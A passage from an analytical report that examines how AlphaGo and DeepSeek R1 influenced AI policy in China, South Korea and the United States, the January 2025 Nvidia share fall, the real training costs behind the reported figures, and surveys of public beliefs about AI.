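(Ding also gets some dates wrong, putting the Seoul match in February in one passage and moving Ke's match to May 2016. A reader who relied on the second date would place Ke's defeat before the decision to write the plan, when it came about ten months after.)

### Was most of China watching?

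Kai-Fu Lee writes that the five games in Seoul drew more than 280 million Chinese viewers. This is hard to square with DeepMind's own figure of over 200 million people worldwide. One possible explanation is that somebody added up the audiences of the separate games, which would make the average

$$\frac{280 \text{ million}}{5} = 56 \text{ million viewers a game}$$

That is still an enormous audience for Go, but it counts many people several times.

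The 280 million figure is also for the Seoul match, not Ke's match the following year. In January 2019 Newsweek described Ke losing "with most of China watching". The phrase is the magazine's own, though it is easy to mistake for one of the Kai-Fu Lee quotations around it. Even 280 million would be only about a fifth of China's population. Most Chinese viewers couldn't watch Ke live, because the government had told broadcasters and online publishers not to stream the game, as The Irish Times' *Computer wins first Go game but censorship leaves Chinese in dark* reported at the time. Martin (2017), in *Chinese Fans Trash Blackout As Google AI Wins Again*, described fans struggling to find out what was happening.

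Sixth Tone (2017), a Shanghai news site, reported that Chinese internet users rallied behind Ke as a hero. For government policy, it matters more that Chinese officials watched the first game in person, as Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017) reported.

Ding suggests that the authorities banned live coverage to protect national pride. If so, the ban would be a sign that the defeat hurt. But Google was also trying to return to the Chinese market, as Fortune noted, and officials may not have wanted to give the company three days of free publicity.

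### What was already under way

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | The State Council issues a guideline on "Internet Plus", a drive to spread internet technology through the economy |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan under that guideline |
| July 2016 | Senior engineers propose a national AI program |
| October 2016 | The Obama administration publishes the first of three reports on AI |
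| February 2017 | AI joins China's list of major science projects for 2030 |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council publishes the AI plan |

*"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, introduces the May 2016 document as one of China's earliest national strategies for the AI industry. The plan came out ten weeks after the match in Seoul, so officials had time to add material in response. But the stated purpose at the start of the Chinese text is to carry out the 2015 guideline.

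Its targets were for China's AI technology and industry to be broadly in step with the rest of the world by 2018, with a market on the scale of 100 billion yuan. The 2017 plan's first target was for China's AI to be in step with advanced world levels by 2020, with a core industry worth more than 150 billion yuan. The two sums don't measure quite the same thing, but the first step of the 2017 plan looks a lot like the earlier goal with a later date. The new part was its ambition for 2025 and 2030, and those dates made the headlines. DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*, from a Stanford project that translates Chinese technology policy, suggests that even the plan's drafters might call the specific targets educated guesses.

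Evidence from the summer of 2016 gives some support to both sides. At a State Council Information Office (2016) briefing in July, four months after Seoul, the vice minister of science, Li Meng, presented 15 major projects for 2030, covering quantum communication, brain science, big data, and smart manufacturing and robots. AI had no project of its own, which doesn't suggest a government in shock. But that same month, the engineer Xu Kuangdi and other members of China's national academies proposed a major AI program. Li said at the State Council Information Office (2017) briefing on the finished plan that the leadership quickly accepted the proposal. Seven months later, about 11 months after Seoul, AI became the sixteenth project. The US government moved only a little faster after Sputnik, when Congress and President Eisenhower took just under ten months to pass the law creating NASA.

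Li never mentioned AlphaGo at the 2017 briefing. He came closest when he said that AI could exceed the human brain in some specialized areas, including strategic contests. The omission proves little, because an official would be unlikely to credit a foreign company's program with inspiring a national plan. Chinese engineers who argued for the new program discussed AlphaGo, but only as one example in a long list that included search engines, smart cities and the phone game Pokémon Go.

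The drafters were more open about the influence of foreign examples. In its opening section, *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), DigiChina's full English translation, justifies the plan on the grounds that the major developed countries had made AI a national strategy. Li told reporters that his colleagues had studied foreign plans and the approach of big foreign companies, and had been struck most by how hard those companies worked to recruit talent. Ding reports that some analysts saw similarities between the Chinese plan and the Obama administration's reports, and that the first of those reports also set off a spike in Baidu searches. Xu's group made its proposal three months before the first report appeared, so the reports can't have started the process, but they could easily have shaped the plan's contents. Ding sensibly warns that American analysts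 may overrate American influence because they assume that other governments react as theirs would.

The 2017 plan also had domestic motives. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, saw it as partly the work of a science ministry that was losing influence and wanted to stay relevant. The May 2016 plan had put four agencies in charge of AI, while the 2017 plan created an office inside the science ministry. In the same analysis, Rogier Creemers of Leiden University called the plan "not a moonshot" but a product of China's tradition of central planning, with a long list of aims and little on how to reach them. Laskai gave a similar reading in *Beijing's AI Strategy*. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) reported that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

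### Cause or occasion?

AlphaGo may have caused the change in policy, or it may have given officials a good moment to announce something they would have done anyway. To judge which, a historian would want the text of the July 2016 proposal, any drafts from before March 2016, and the government's AI spending year by year. The case that AlphaGo was the cause would be much stronger if it was the proposal's main argument, or if spending jumped sharply just after the match with no earlier upward trend.

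The Chinese government put the other 15 projects for 2030 on its list without any televised defeat, so it doesn't need one to set a research priority. The United States and Canada both published AI strategies before China did, though AlphaGo had not beaten a national champion of either country. In a text Ding translates, researchers from the Chinese company Tencent and a government institute described China as following those two countries. By 2016, progress in deep learning was leading many governments to consider making AI a priority.

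China would very likely have had an AI plan without AlphaGo, though perhaps a later or less ambitious one. The strongest case for the match's influence is the change between July 2016 and February 2017, when AI went from being one part of other projects to having its own project.

### South Korea's trillion won

AlphaGo's influence is easier to see in South Korea because the government responded so quickly. On March 17, 2016, two days after Lee Sedol lost the last game, it announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $860 million, on AI over five years, and said it hoped to draw another 2.5 trillion won from companies. President Park Geun-hye credited AlphaGo directly, saying the country was lucky that the "AlphaGo shock" had taught it the importance of AI before it was too late.

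However, the government could not have designed a trillion-won program in two days. It had already been planning an AI research institute with large Korean companies, and a state-funded language project called Exobrain had been running since 2013. The match surely determined when the program was announced and probably influenced its size.

The size is less dramatic than it sounds. Spread evenly, the money came to 200 billion won a year, at a time when the government's whole research budget was about 19 trillion:

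$$\frac{200 \text{ billion}}{19{,}000 \text{ billion}} \approx 1\%$$

It is harder to establish how much of this money was new and how much the government spent. A five-year total can include projects that ministries were already funding. Parliament impeached Park in December 2016 over an unrelated scandal, and she left office the following March, with most of the five years still to run. A report that Korea "invested" a trillion won because of AlphaGo presents a promise as money already spent. In 2018 her successor's government announced its own AI program of 2.2 trillion won over five years. The two periods overlap, so adding the two sums could count some of the money twice.

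### How a Chinese plan became an American race

The Axios story on the Chinese plan ran under the headline "China declares AI war with U.S.," which reduced the plan to one of its themes. At the briefing the day after the plan came out, a reporter from Phoenix TV asked Li whether China meant to challenge American dominance, and he replied that the plan wasn't aimed at any country. His answer was diplomatic, because the drafters had called AI a new focus of international competition and written about seizing the initiative. But the plan also covers hospitals, traffic, pensions and an aging population, and Ding concludes that economic benefit was the main immediate motive.

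American fears of losing an AI race slightly predate this plan, although Transformer's 2026 investigation *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates them to the plan's publication. In October 2016 The Washington Post ran the headline "China has now eclipsed us in AI research", based on a chart of paper counts in an Obama administration report. The plan did give people who wanted to talk about a race an official Chinese document to cite, with dates in it.

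Transformer shows how useful this was to American companies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build AI with general human ability, and that his company needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, testifying after a scandal over Facebook's handling of users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, created by Congress and chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, urged a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad controls on chip exports to China in October 2022.

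This is a persuasive account of who repeated the story and what they asked for. It is less good at showing that the story produced the policies, because many of the same officials had independent reasons to worry about China's armed forces. Transformer also discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which paid for some of the policy groups it describes. Its strongest point is about content. China's later "AI+" initiative concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries and doesn't mention general human-level AI at all, so Washington may have been picturing a different race from the one Beijing was running. (In January 2025 the Sputnik comparison returned with the roles reversed, and DeepSeek's R1 as the satellite.)

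### Kissinger and the chess program

AlphaGo and AlphaZero also reached American foreign policy circles through Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state. In June 2018 *The Atlantic* printed his essay "How the Enlightenment Ends", in which he traced his interest in AI to a conference talk about a program that would soon challenge Go champions. Three years later he published *The Age of AI* with Schmidt and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. The book opens with AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish.

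| Statement | Check |
|---|---|
| Essay: the Go program received the basic rules and learned by playing itself | Wrong for AlphaGo, which first learned from about 30 million human moves. Right for AlphaGo Zero |
| Essay: AlphaZero received only the rules of chess and no human games | Right, though people also designed its search and its network |
| Essay: in a few hours it reached a skill that took humans 1,500 years | The hours are right, with about 5,000 chips. No human has ever played at that level |
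| Book: the scores of AlphaZero's 2017 and 2018 matches with Stockfish | Right |
| Book: four hours of training made it the best chess program | Shown only for fast games |
| Book: earlier programs relied on moves that humans had conceived and uploaded | Mostly wrong |
| Book: no human had ever beaten it | True, but DeepMind never released it, and people had long since stopped beating the best ordinary programs |

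The statement about uploaded moves is the most misleading. Stockfish found its moves by searching, and it played the 2017 match without an opening book, the one place where it could have stored human moves. The main difference was that people had written Stockfish's rules for evaluating positions by hand, while AlphaZero had learned to evaluate them through training. That is a big difference, but smaller than the one between copying and thinking, which is roughly what a reader of the book would take away.

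Kissinger's larger worry, that leaders would come to rely on machines whose recommendations nobody could explain, doesn't depend on these details. AlphaZero is a fair illustration, since its judgment is encoded in millions of numbers that no grandmaster can interpret. But it is a poor guide to military strategy, because a general can't see the whole battlefield or fight millions of practice wars.

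The essay called for a presidential commission on AI, and that August Congress created the one that Schmidt chaired. Representative Elise Stefanik had introduced a bill for such a commission in March, before Kissinger's essay appeared, so the idea did not originate with the essay. Schmidt is the more direct connection to AlphaGo, since he watched in person as Ke Jie lost to it in Wuzhen in May 2017. But his commission's 2021 warning was about China's "plans, resources and progress" and had little to do with Go.

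## How did the DeepSeek R1 story affect markets and policy?

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025. Within a week its free app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American App Store. On Monday, January 27, shares in Nvidia, whose chips train most large AI models, fell 16.86%. According to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025), no company had ever lost more market value in a day. Many reports explained the panic by saying that a Chinese company had matched the best American models for less than $6 million. DeepSeek had published a figure of that size, but it was for a different model and estimated only part of the cost. The misreading probably contributed to the fall in share prices. It had much less effect on governments, whose officials worried mainly about who had made R1 and on whose chips.

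### The last week of January

Before American markets opened that Monday, Fortune ran the headline *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025), quoting the venture capitalist's description of R1.

The selling went well beyond chipmakers. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that Constellation Energy fell 20% and Vistra, another power company, lost more than a quarter of its value. These shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected AI to need enormous amounts of electricity. A better Chinese chatbot would not in itself threaten American power companies, so the fall suggests that sellers believed AI could be cheap and weren't just worried about a new competitor.

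Yet the $6 million figure was a month old. Willison had written in December that it was now possible to train one of the world's best models for less than that. By late January, investors were also reacting to R1 itself, its hugely popular app and heavy press coverage, and we can't separate their effects from share prices alone. Nvidia's shares had also risen 171% in 2024, according to NBC DFW's *Nvidia sheds almost $600 billion in market cap*, so the price already reflected a lot of optimism.

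The same report quoted analysts at the investment bank Cantor, who called the fear of falling demand for chips "farthest from the truth" and recommended buying Nvidia. They expected people to use more AI as it became cheaper. Engelsberg Ideas' *China's AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems* supported this argument by citing the economist William Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the demand for coal. Cantor's advice proved profitable, as Nvidia's value passed $4 trillion that July.

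President Trump, speaking to House Republicans on Monday evening, was more careful about the cost than many headline writers. Most reports quoted his remark that R1 should be a "wake-up call". According to The Daily Wire, he also thought that cheap AI would be good for American companies if the story was true, and added that "nobody really knows if it is".

### What the $6 million paid for

The number comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). V3 is a chatbot, and DeepSeek later built R1 from its pretrained version. The company counted the hours its chips had run and multiplied them by an assumed rental price:

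$$2.788 \text{ million chip-hours} \times \$2 = \$5.576 \text{ million}$$

The chips were H800s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the American export rules of 2022. The total is an estimate of what renting them would have cost. DeepSeek stated that the total excluded "prior research and ablation experiments". (In an ablation, researchers train a model without one of its parts to see what that part contributes.) Buying the 2,048 chips would have cost far more, about $61 million at $30,000 each.

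R1's own figure, $294,000, appeared only in September 2025, when *Nature* published the paper.

| | V3: $5.576 million | R1: $294,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | December 2024 | September 2025 |
| Chip-hours, at an assumed $2 each | 2.788 million | 147,000 |
| Includes | Pretraining, and the later stages that produced the V3 chatbot | R1-Zero ($202,000), computing to create training examples ($10,000), R1 ($82,000) |
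| Leaves out | Earlier research, test runs, staff, data, buying the chips | The base model, trials on a smaller model, staff and annotators, buying the chips |

So in January no reporter had a training cost for R1. By luck, using V3's did little harm to the arithmetic. V3's total includes only about $10,000 for turning the base model into a chatbot, a stage that R1 skipped. In millions of dollars, R1's training runs therefore come to

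$$5.576 - 0.01 + 0.294 = 5.86$$

Quartz was wrong to write that the December model had cost $5.6 million "to train and develop", because development includes years of salaries and failed experiments. It would have been correct to say that R1's final training runs cost less than $6 million. Creative Strategies' *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that research staff alone can account for 30% to 50% of the cost of a leading model.

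Comparisons with OpenAI were even less reliable. McKenna compared the $6 million with the reported cost of developing o1 and got 3% to 5%. Windows Central's *DeepSeek's ultra-cost-effective AI causes NVIDIA to suffer the largest single day market* reported a claim that DeepSeek outperformed OpenAI "at just 3% of the cost". OpenAI had not published a training cost for o1, and an unofficial estimate may cover the final run or the whole project. Some of these percentages may have compared the prices charged to customers, which are a poor guide to training costs. Engelsberg Ideas reports that R1 was 27 times cheaper per token than o1, which would make its price about 3.7% of o1's.

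Later errors concerned both R1's cost and the source of the $5.6 million figure. The line under the headline in Scientific American gave $300,000 as the cost of making R1, though the article explained that this was in addition to about $6 million for the base model. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a paper about testing AI research tools, presents as correct a fact-check that calls the $5.6 million a "community-derived estimate" that DeepSeek never explicitly reported. DeepSeek had printed the figure in its own report.

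### Comparing like with like

Chip-hours allow a fairer comparison because developers who publish them usually count the same thing. Willison gives the hours for a Meta model, and *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives them for a model OpenAI released in August 2025.

| Model | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 30.8 million | $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
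| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI, 2025) | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |

The American companies used H100s, which calculate as fast as H800s but exchange data with each other faster, so the match isn't exact. Still, V3 took about an eleventh of Meta's hours, even though the difference in chips favored Meta. This was a big saving, and a simple rule of thumb explains most of it. The number of calculations in pretraining is roughly six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. Llama used all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. V3 has 671 billion, but its "mixture of experts" design uses only 37 billion at a time. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the ratio is

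$$\frac{405 \times 15}{37 \times 14.8} \approx 11$$

Other laboratories already knew this design, but DeepSeek made it work unusually well on chips with slower connections. Reinforcement learning did not contribute to the saving, although the public heard the figure in a story about a reasoning model.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The close match makes DeepSeek's figure credible but less revolutionary than it sounded.

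The closest comparison for R1's reinforcement learning stage is that of MiniMax-M1, another Chinese model. *Buy versus Build* reports that MiniMax-M1's took about 258,000 chip-hours and cost $530,000. R1's was cheaper, but not astonishingly so.

### Bans and bills

On January 28 the US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", citing "potential security and ethical concerns" (TechNode, 2025). That Friday, Taiwan barred government employees from using it, saying it could expose sensitive data to Beijing (Lokmat Times, *US Commerce Secretary nominee Howard Lutnick accuses DeepSeek*). Texas banned the app from state devices the same day, and Australia banned it from federal government devices the following week.

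On January 29 Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill that would have cut off much of America's trade and research cooperation with China in AI. In February Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a narrower bill to keep DeepSeek off US government devices, after security researchers had found code in it that could send data to a Chinese state-owned telecom company.

Officials cited data security and the company's nationality as reasons for these measures. Neither the cost of training nor the method mattered, though the cost story may have helped indirectly by making the app famous enough to draw officials' attention. Some coverage also confused the app with the model. The app sends what users type to DeepSeek's servers in China, but people who download R1's parameters and run the model on their own computers send DeepSeek nothing.

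DeepSeek also became an argument for decisions already made. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that R1's success showed Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's order on AI safety. Trump had revoked it on January 20, the day R1 came out, so R1 can't have been the reason. The announcement of the $500 billion Stargate data center project, on January 21, also came before the panic.

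### Tighter or looser chip controls?

At his Senate confirmation hearing on January 29, Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, said that DeepSeek had bought "tons" of Nvidia chips and "found their ways around" the export rules. He promised a very strong response, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). Asia Times reported that he attributed DeepSeek's "dirt cheap" models to those chips and to the company's reliance on Meta's open models. The claim about Meta has little basis. Two of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1 were built on Meta's Llama, as *DeepSeek-R1* states, but R1 itself was built on DeepSeek's own V3.

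Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley gave a better account of the chips in a letter to Lutnick on February 3, which the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published. They called DeepSeek "an export control failure", but explained that a gap in the 2022 rules had let Nvidia sell H800s to China until the government closed it in 2023. They don't mention the $6 million, which would have weakened their case that DeepSeek had needed "a large cache" of advanced chips. They asked Lutnick to restrict the H20, a less powerful chip that Nvidia was still selling to China, and to strengthen a new rule on chip exports worldwide.

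The misreading could have mattered more on the other side of the debate. If $6 million covered everything a company needed to compete, export controls would look hopeless, because governments can't reliably stop a couple of thousand chips from crossing a border. But a company also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. DeepSeek's servers struggled with demand that week, according to Engelsberg Ideas.

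The main official argument for looser controls, however, was that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into making its own. Sacks made this argument, which didn't depend on cost, as Transformer reports. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 but moved to lift the curbs in July, over objections from Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025). Trump later approved sales of the more powerful H200, which members of Congress opposed in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Amo (2026).

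V3's efficiency did enter the argument directly in January 2026, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP (2026), wrote to Lutnick that Nvidia's engineers had helped DeepSeek to train efficiently. As evidence he quoted a statement in an internal Nvidia document that V3 "requires only 2.788M H800 GPU hours for its full training". The same sentence appears in the public abstract of DeepSeek's December 2024 report. Moolenaar used the number correctly, as chip-hours, but quoting it from Nvidia's files made it sound new. His main concern was that the Chinese military was using DeepSeek's models, so he wanted strict enforcement even if it stopped H200 sales to China altogether.

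### China's response

The Chinese government had noticed DeepSeek before Wall Street did. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on the day R1 came out. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that R1 gave China's leaders new confidence because it seemed to close the gap that ChatGPT had opened in 2022. Local governments and state-owned companies rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models, while the authorities tightened control over the company. Reportedly, provincial officials screened its investors and some employees surrendered their passports because they had access to possible state secrets.

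Singer and Sheehan see a pattern in which China loosens control over technology when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. The screening and the passports fit this well. Some of their other examples are weaker evidence of R1's influence. Regulators adopted rules on labeling AI-generated content in March 2025, but had published a draft in September 2024. The "AI+" drive to spread AI through the economy also began before R1, though DeepSeek's free models gave it technology to spread.

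Cost did matter here, but mostly the cost of using a model. A province can adapt a free model for a fraction of what it would spend on training its own, regardless of what DeepSeek spent. Private investors didn't share the excitement. Venture funding for Chinese AI startups was almost 50% lower in the first quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

### An ordinary step or a real surprise?

The main argument that the press exaggerated concerns cost. The chip-hours used to train V3 fit known formulas, and the saving came from a known design. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that week that V3's cost was roughly in line with the usual yearly fall in costs. He also wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, not billions. gpt-oss later took fewer chip-hours to train than V3, although it is a smaller model.

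The argument that the coverage corrected an underestimate rests on R1's performance. By January 24, before the crash, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in one ranking on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models' answers. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, wrote that the American assumption of a lasting lead now looked like "hubris". That judgment holds up even if R1 cost much more than reported, since few Americans had expected a Chinese company to match o1 within months at any price. R1 did trail o1 in some areas, such as on SimpleQA, the test of short factual questions, where it got 30.1% right and o1 got 47.0%.

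The Sputnik comparison fit the surprise better than the rest of the story. The Soviet Union launched its satellite on its own rocket, while DeepSeek trained R1 on American chips and released the model for free. Andreessen's firm, which invests in AI, continued the comparison in *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025). Engelsberg Ideas suggested that historians might choose AlphaGo's 2016 victory as the Sputnik moment instead.

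A year later, Siegler's *DeepSought* called R1 a "Sputnik Moment" that had "sputtered", but still something of a wake-up call. *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, a 2026 essay in *American Affairs*, argued that commentators had "overstated" DeepSeek's technical advances, but that their shock showed how complacent Americans had become about Chinese AI. It warned that many still expected Chinese models to stay behind forever.

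## What did the public come to expect?

Ordinary people's expectations after AlphaGo or R1 are much harder to recover than share prices or government plans, which leave records. Commentators often described the public's mood very confidently, but they had little data. The best evidence is about Go players, who kept records of their games and could eventually run programs like AlphaGo themselves.

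### Fear in Seoul

For *Us vs. Them* (2017), researchers interviewed 22 people about the match between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol. The interviewees spoke of AlphaGo as an "other", as if it were comparable to a human being, and feared that it might come back as a threat to human existence. AlphaGo could only play Go, so they had inferred much more from the match than its result showed.

Twenty-two interviews can show that some people thought this way, but not how many did. They cannot show that the match or its coverage caused the fear, because that would take a comparison with similar people who hadn't followed the match. The fear could also have come from films about murderous computers, which are much older than AlphaGo.

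Claims about South Korea as a whole had even less evidence behind them. Gizmodo ran a headline describing the country as "freaking out". *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016), published a week after the match, relied on news reports for its claim that many South Koreans now feared AI even more. It also cited a new British survey in which 60% of people feared that AI would take over jobs and 36% that it would destroy humanity. That survey is evidence about British opinion, but showing that the match frightened South Koreans would have required polling them before and after it.

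The fear is still plausible, though it wasn't the only reaction. Gizmodo also relayed a Korea Herald report that interest in Go had exploded, with adults and children flocking to academies. *"Alphago Shock" and AI's Effect on Korean Society* (Maeng, 2018) treats "AlphaGo shock" as a buzzword and examines the rhetoric of the people who used it. This seems the right approach, because the phrase is good evidence about the politicians and commentators who kept repeating it but weaker evidence about everyone else.

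### What newspapers printed and what people opened

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, studied The New York Times from January 1986 to May 2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs mentioning AI or robots from more than 3 million articles, and paid three online workers to rate each paragraph. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, more than six years before AlphaGo's match in Seoul.

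Worries about losing control of AI also grew, and the share of AI articles that mentioned them more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. This trend rests on only 231 paragraphs over thirty years, and a paragraph got the label if just one of three workers voted for it. When Fast and Horvitz checked that rule on another label, military uses, about one paragraph in five was a false alarm. The data end two months after the Seoul match, so they can't show how AlphaGo affected the coverage, but they do show that the Times was printing more about uncontrollable machines before AlphaGo.

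Despite the paper's title, these figures measure a newspaper's coverage, not its readers' opinions. Fast and Horvitz call the archive a proxy for public opinion, and they tested that idea on Reddit, a discussion site. They trained a program on their labeled paragraphs, ran it on posts about AI from 2010 to 2015, and found that mentions of losing control rose there too. The newspaper may have influenced Reddit users, or both may have been reacting to the same events, such as public warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

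In the Times study, optimistic articles outnumbered critical ones throughout, while some particular worries became more common. A later review of research on public attitudes, *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), wrongly describes the study as finding a turn from largely optimistic to more critical coverage.

Coverage can directly affect only the people who see it. In *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025) used the browsing records of 900 American adults, rather than their memories, for March 2025, some weeks after the DeepSeek panic.

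| Visited at least once in the month | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Any page that mentioned AI | 93% |
| A news page that mentioned AI | 52% |
| A page mainly about AI, including chatbots | 49% |
| A news article that discussed AI in depth | 8% |

The records leave out television, apps and devices that the researchers didn't track, so true exposure was higher. Still, 8% is only about 70 people out of 900. Very few readers will reach a careful explanation of how a program was trained if it appears in the twelfth paragraph, and many more will see only the headline.

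### Can coverage change minds?

Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of attitudes to AI. The clearest evidence that framing matters comes from a 2021 experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans. Participants who read about AI as technological progress were more supportive of related policies, and those who read about its risks were less supportive. The experimenters decided who read what, so the difference can't be due to optimists choosing more positive articles.

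Experiments like this make up about 12% of the reviewed studies, while ordinary surveys make up nearly 60%. One American survey found that people who followed AI news could feel both more trust and more fear. Another linked poor understanding of AI to being more easily swayed by negative framing. Such surveys don't show whether the news makes people fearful or fearful people follow the news.

The review covers only work in English, reports that most studies don't define words like "trust", and doesn't systematically include attitudes to speculative AI with general human ability. It has no subject category for games. Framing can shift the opinions people state in an experiment, but this doesn't establish that headlines about self-taught programs changed what people expect of AI.

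In a 2020 survey of 264 visitors to an American state fair, 88% wrongly believed that surgical robots already operated autonomously. "Robot teaches itself" headlines might encourage such a belief, but so might the word "robot". The respondents were also all fairgoers, who may not represent the wider public.

### What Americans think chatbots do

Few Americans seem to think of board games when they think of AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind. Chatbots led with 29%, and robots and science fiction, including *The Terminator*, got 8%. Games fell below the 3% cutoff for the published list. The share who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in 2022 to 48% in 2026, so many people probably formed their expectations from ChatGPT and its rivals.

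In an August 2025 survey, the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a chatbot does when it answers a question. Aigazine reports a sample of 2,301 adults, and *How do people think AI works?* (2026) discusses the answers.

| Belief | Share |
|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| It guesses the next words from patterns it learned | 28% |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
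| A person in the background writes the answer | 6% |

Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the guessing answer. That answer, which the survey counted as correct, is the best of the four, but it describes pretraining better than it describes a reasoning model. Many chatbots can also search the web, so some of the 45% may have had that in mind.

In a March 2026 poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), only 21% of Americans thought they could trust AI-generated information most or almost all of the time, although 51% used AI for research. That is less trust than might be expected from people who think a chatbot retrieves stored facts. The AP-NORC Center's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that 20% considered it easy to verify whether such information is accurate. Neither poll included a question about the claim, made in 2024 news reports, that models check their own answers, but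 these figures would be surprisingly low if most people had believed it.

There is less evidence that the public came to expect humanlike reasoning. In *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025), 49% of American users of language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. They may have meant that the models reason better, or only that the models know more facts. People can also think a machine outperforms them without thinking it reasons as they do, as most do with a calculator and long division.

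It is even harder to establish whether people think AI systems have goals. Biały and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw ChatGPT as more sentient had more favorable attitudes to AI, whereas the interviewees in *Us vs. Them* dreaded the "other" they had met. So a person can see a program as humanlike without fearing it. Neither study measures how many people believe AI systems have goals, and claims that "the public" believes this are still mostly impressions.

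People also overrate their own understanding. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports a summer 2026 survey of 5,154 adults. While 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, respondents on average judged only 48% of 12 statements about it correctly. Guessing at random would average 50% if the only choices were "accurate" and "inaccurate". Daily users averaged 49%, though 82% of them said they understood the basics.

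Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the report, concluded that use appears to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. Confident people may also be quicker to start using AI, since the report compared different people rather than following the same ones over time. The sample came from a non-random online panel, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% of Americans expected AI to benefit medical research, but only 19% expected it to benefit the economy. The hope for medical research matches what DeepMind promised after its Go victories and partly delivered with AlphaFold. But DeepMind's announcements can't be the only cause, because Fast and Horvitz found that hopes for AI in health care were rising in New York Times coverage long before them.

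### Go players get their own programs

The forum posts that Minocher collected show what Go players wanted from AlphaGo. When one player asked, "What can AlphaGo do for the game?", the most popular reply listed practical uses such as analyzing endgames, creating puzzles about whether a group of stones can survive, and helping amateurs review their games. Others rejected the idea that AlphaGo would "solve" Go by finding provably perfect play. One wrote that it would merely replace the top professionals as the best guide available.

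These expectations were more modest than the *Nature* editorial's "oracle" and turned out to be about right. But the forum's users were mostly English-speaking enthusiasts, so their posts are weak evidence of what players in China, Japan or South Korea expected.

AlphaGo itself couldn't do any of this for them, because DeepMind never released it. On October 20, 2017, two days after the announcement of AlphaGo Zero, the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto worked out what it would take to copy the program. An ordinary computer needed about 9.3 seconds for each move of self-play, against 0.4 seconds for DeepMind's hardware. DeepMind's larger network had trained on 29 million games, so at about 200 moves a game one computer would need

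$$29{,}000{,}000 \times 200 \times 9.3 \text{ seconds} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ years}$$

Pascutto asked for volunteers. Fifty-nine people contributed code to the resulting program, Leela Zero, and many others lent their computers. By the time the project ended in February 2021, Leela Zero had played 21.2 million games against itself, still fewer than DeepMind had generated in 40 days. The volunteers thus learned how much computing it took to train a program that news reports had described as running on four chips.

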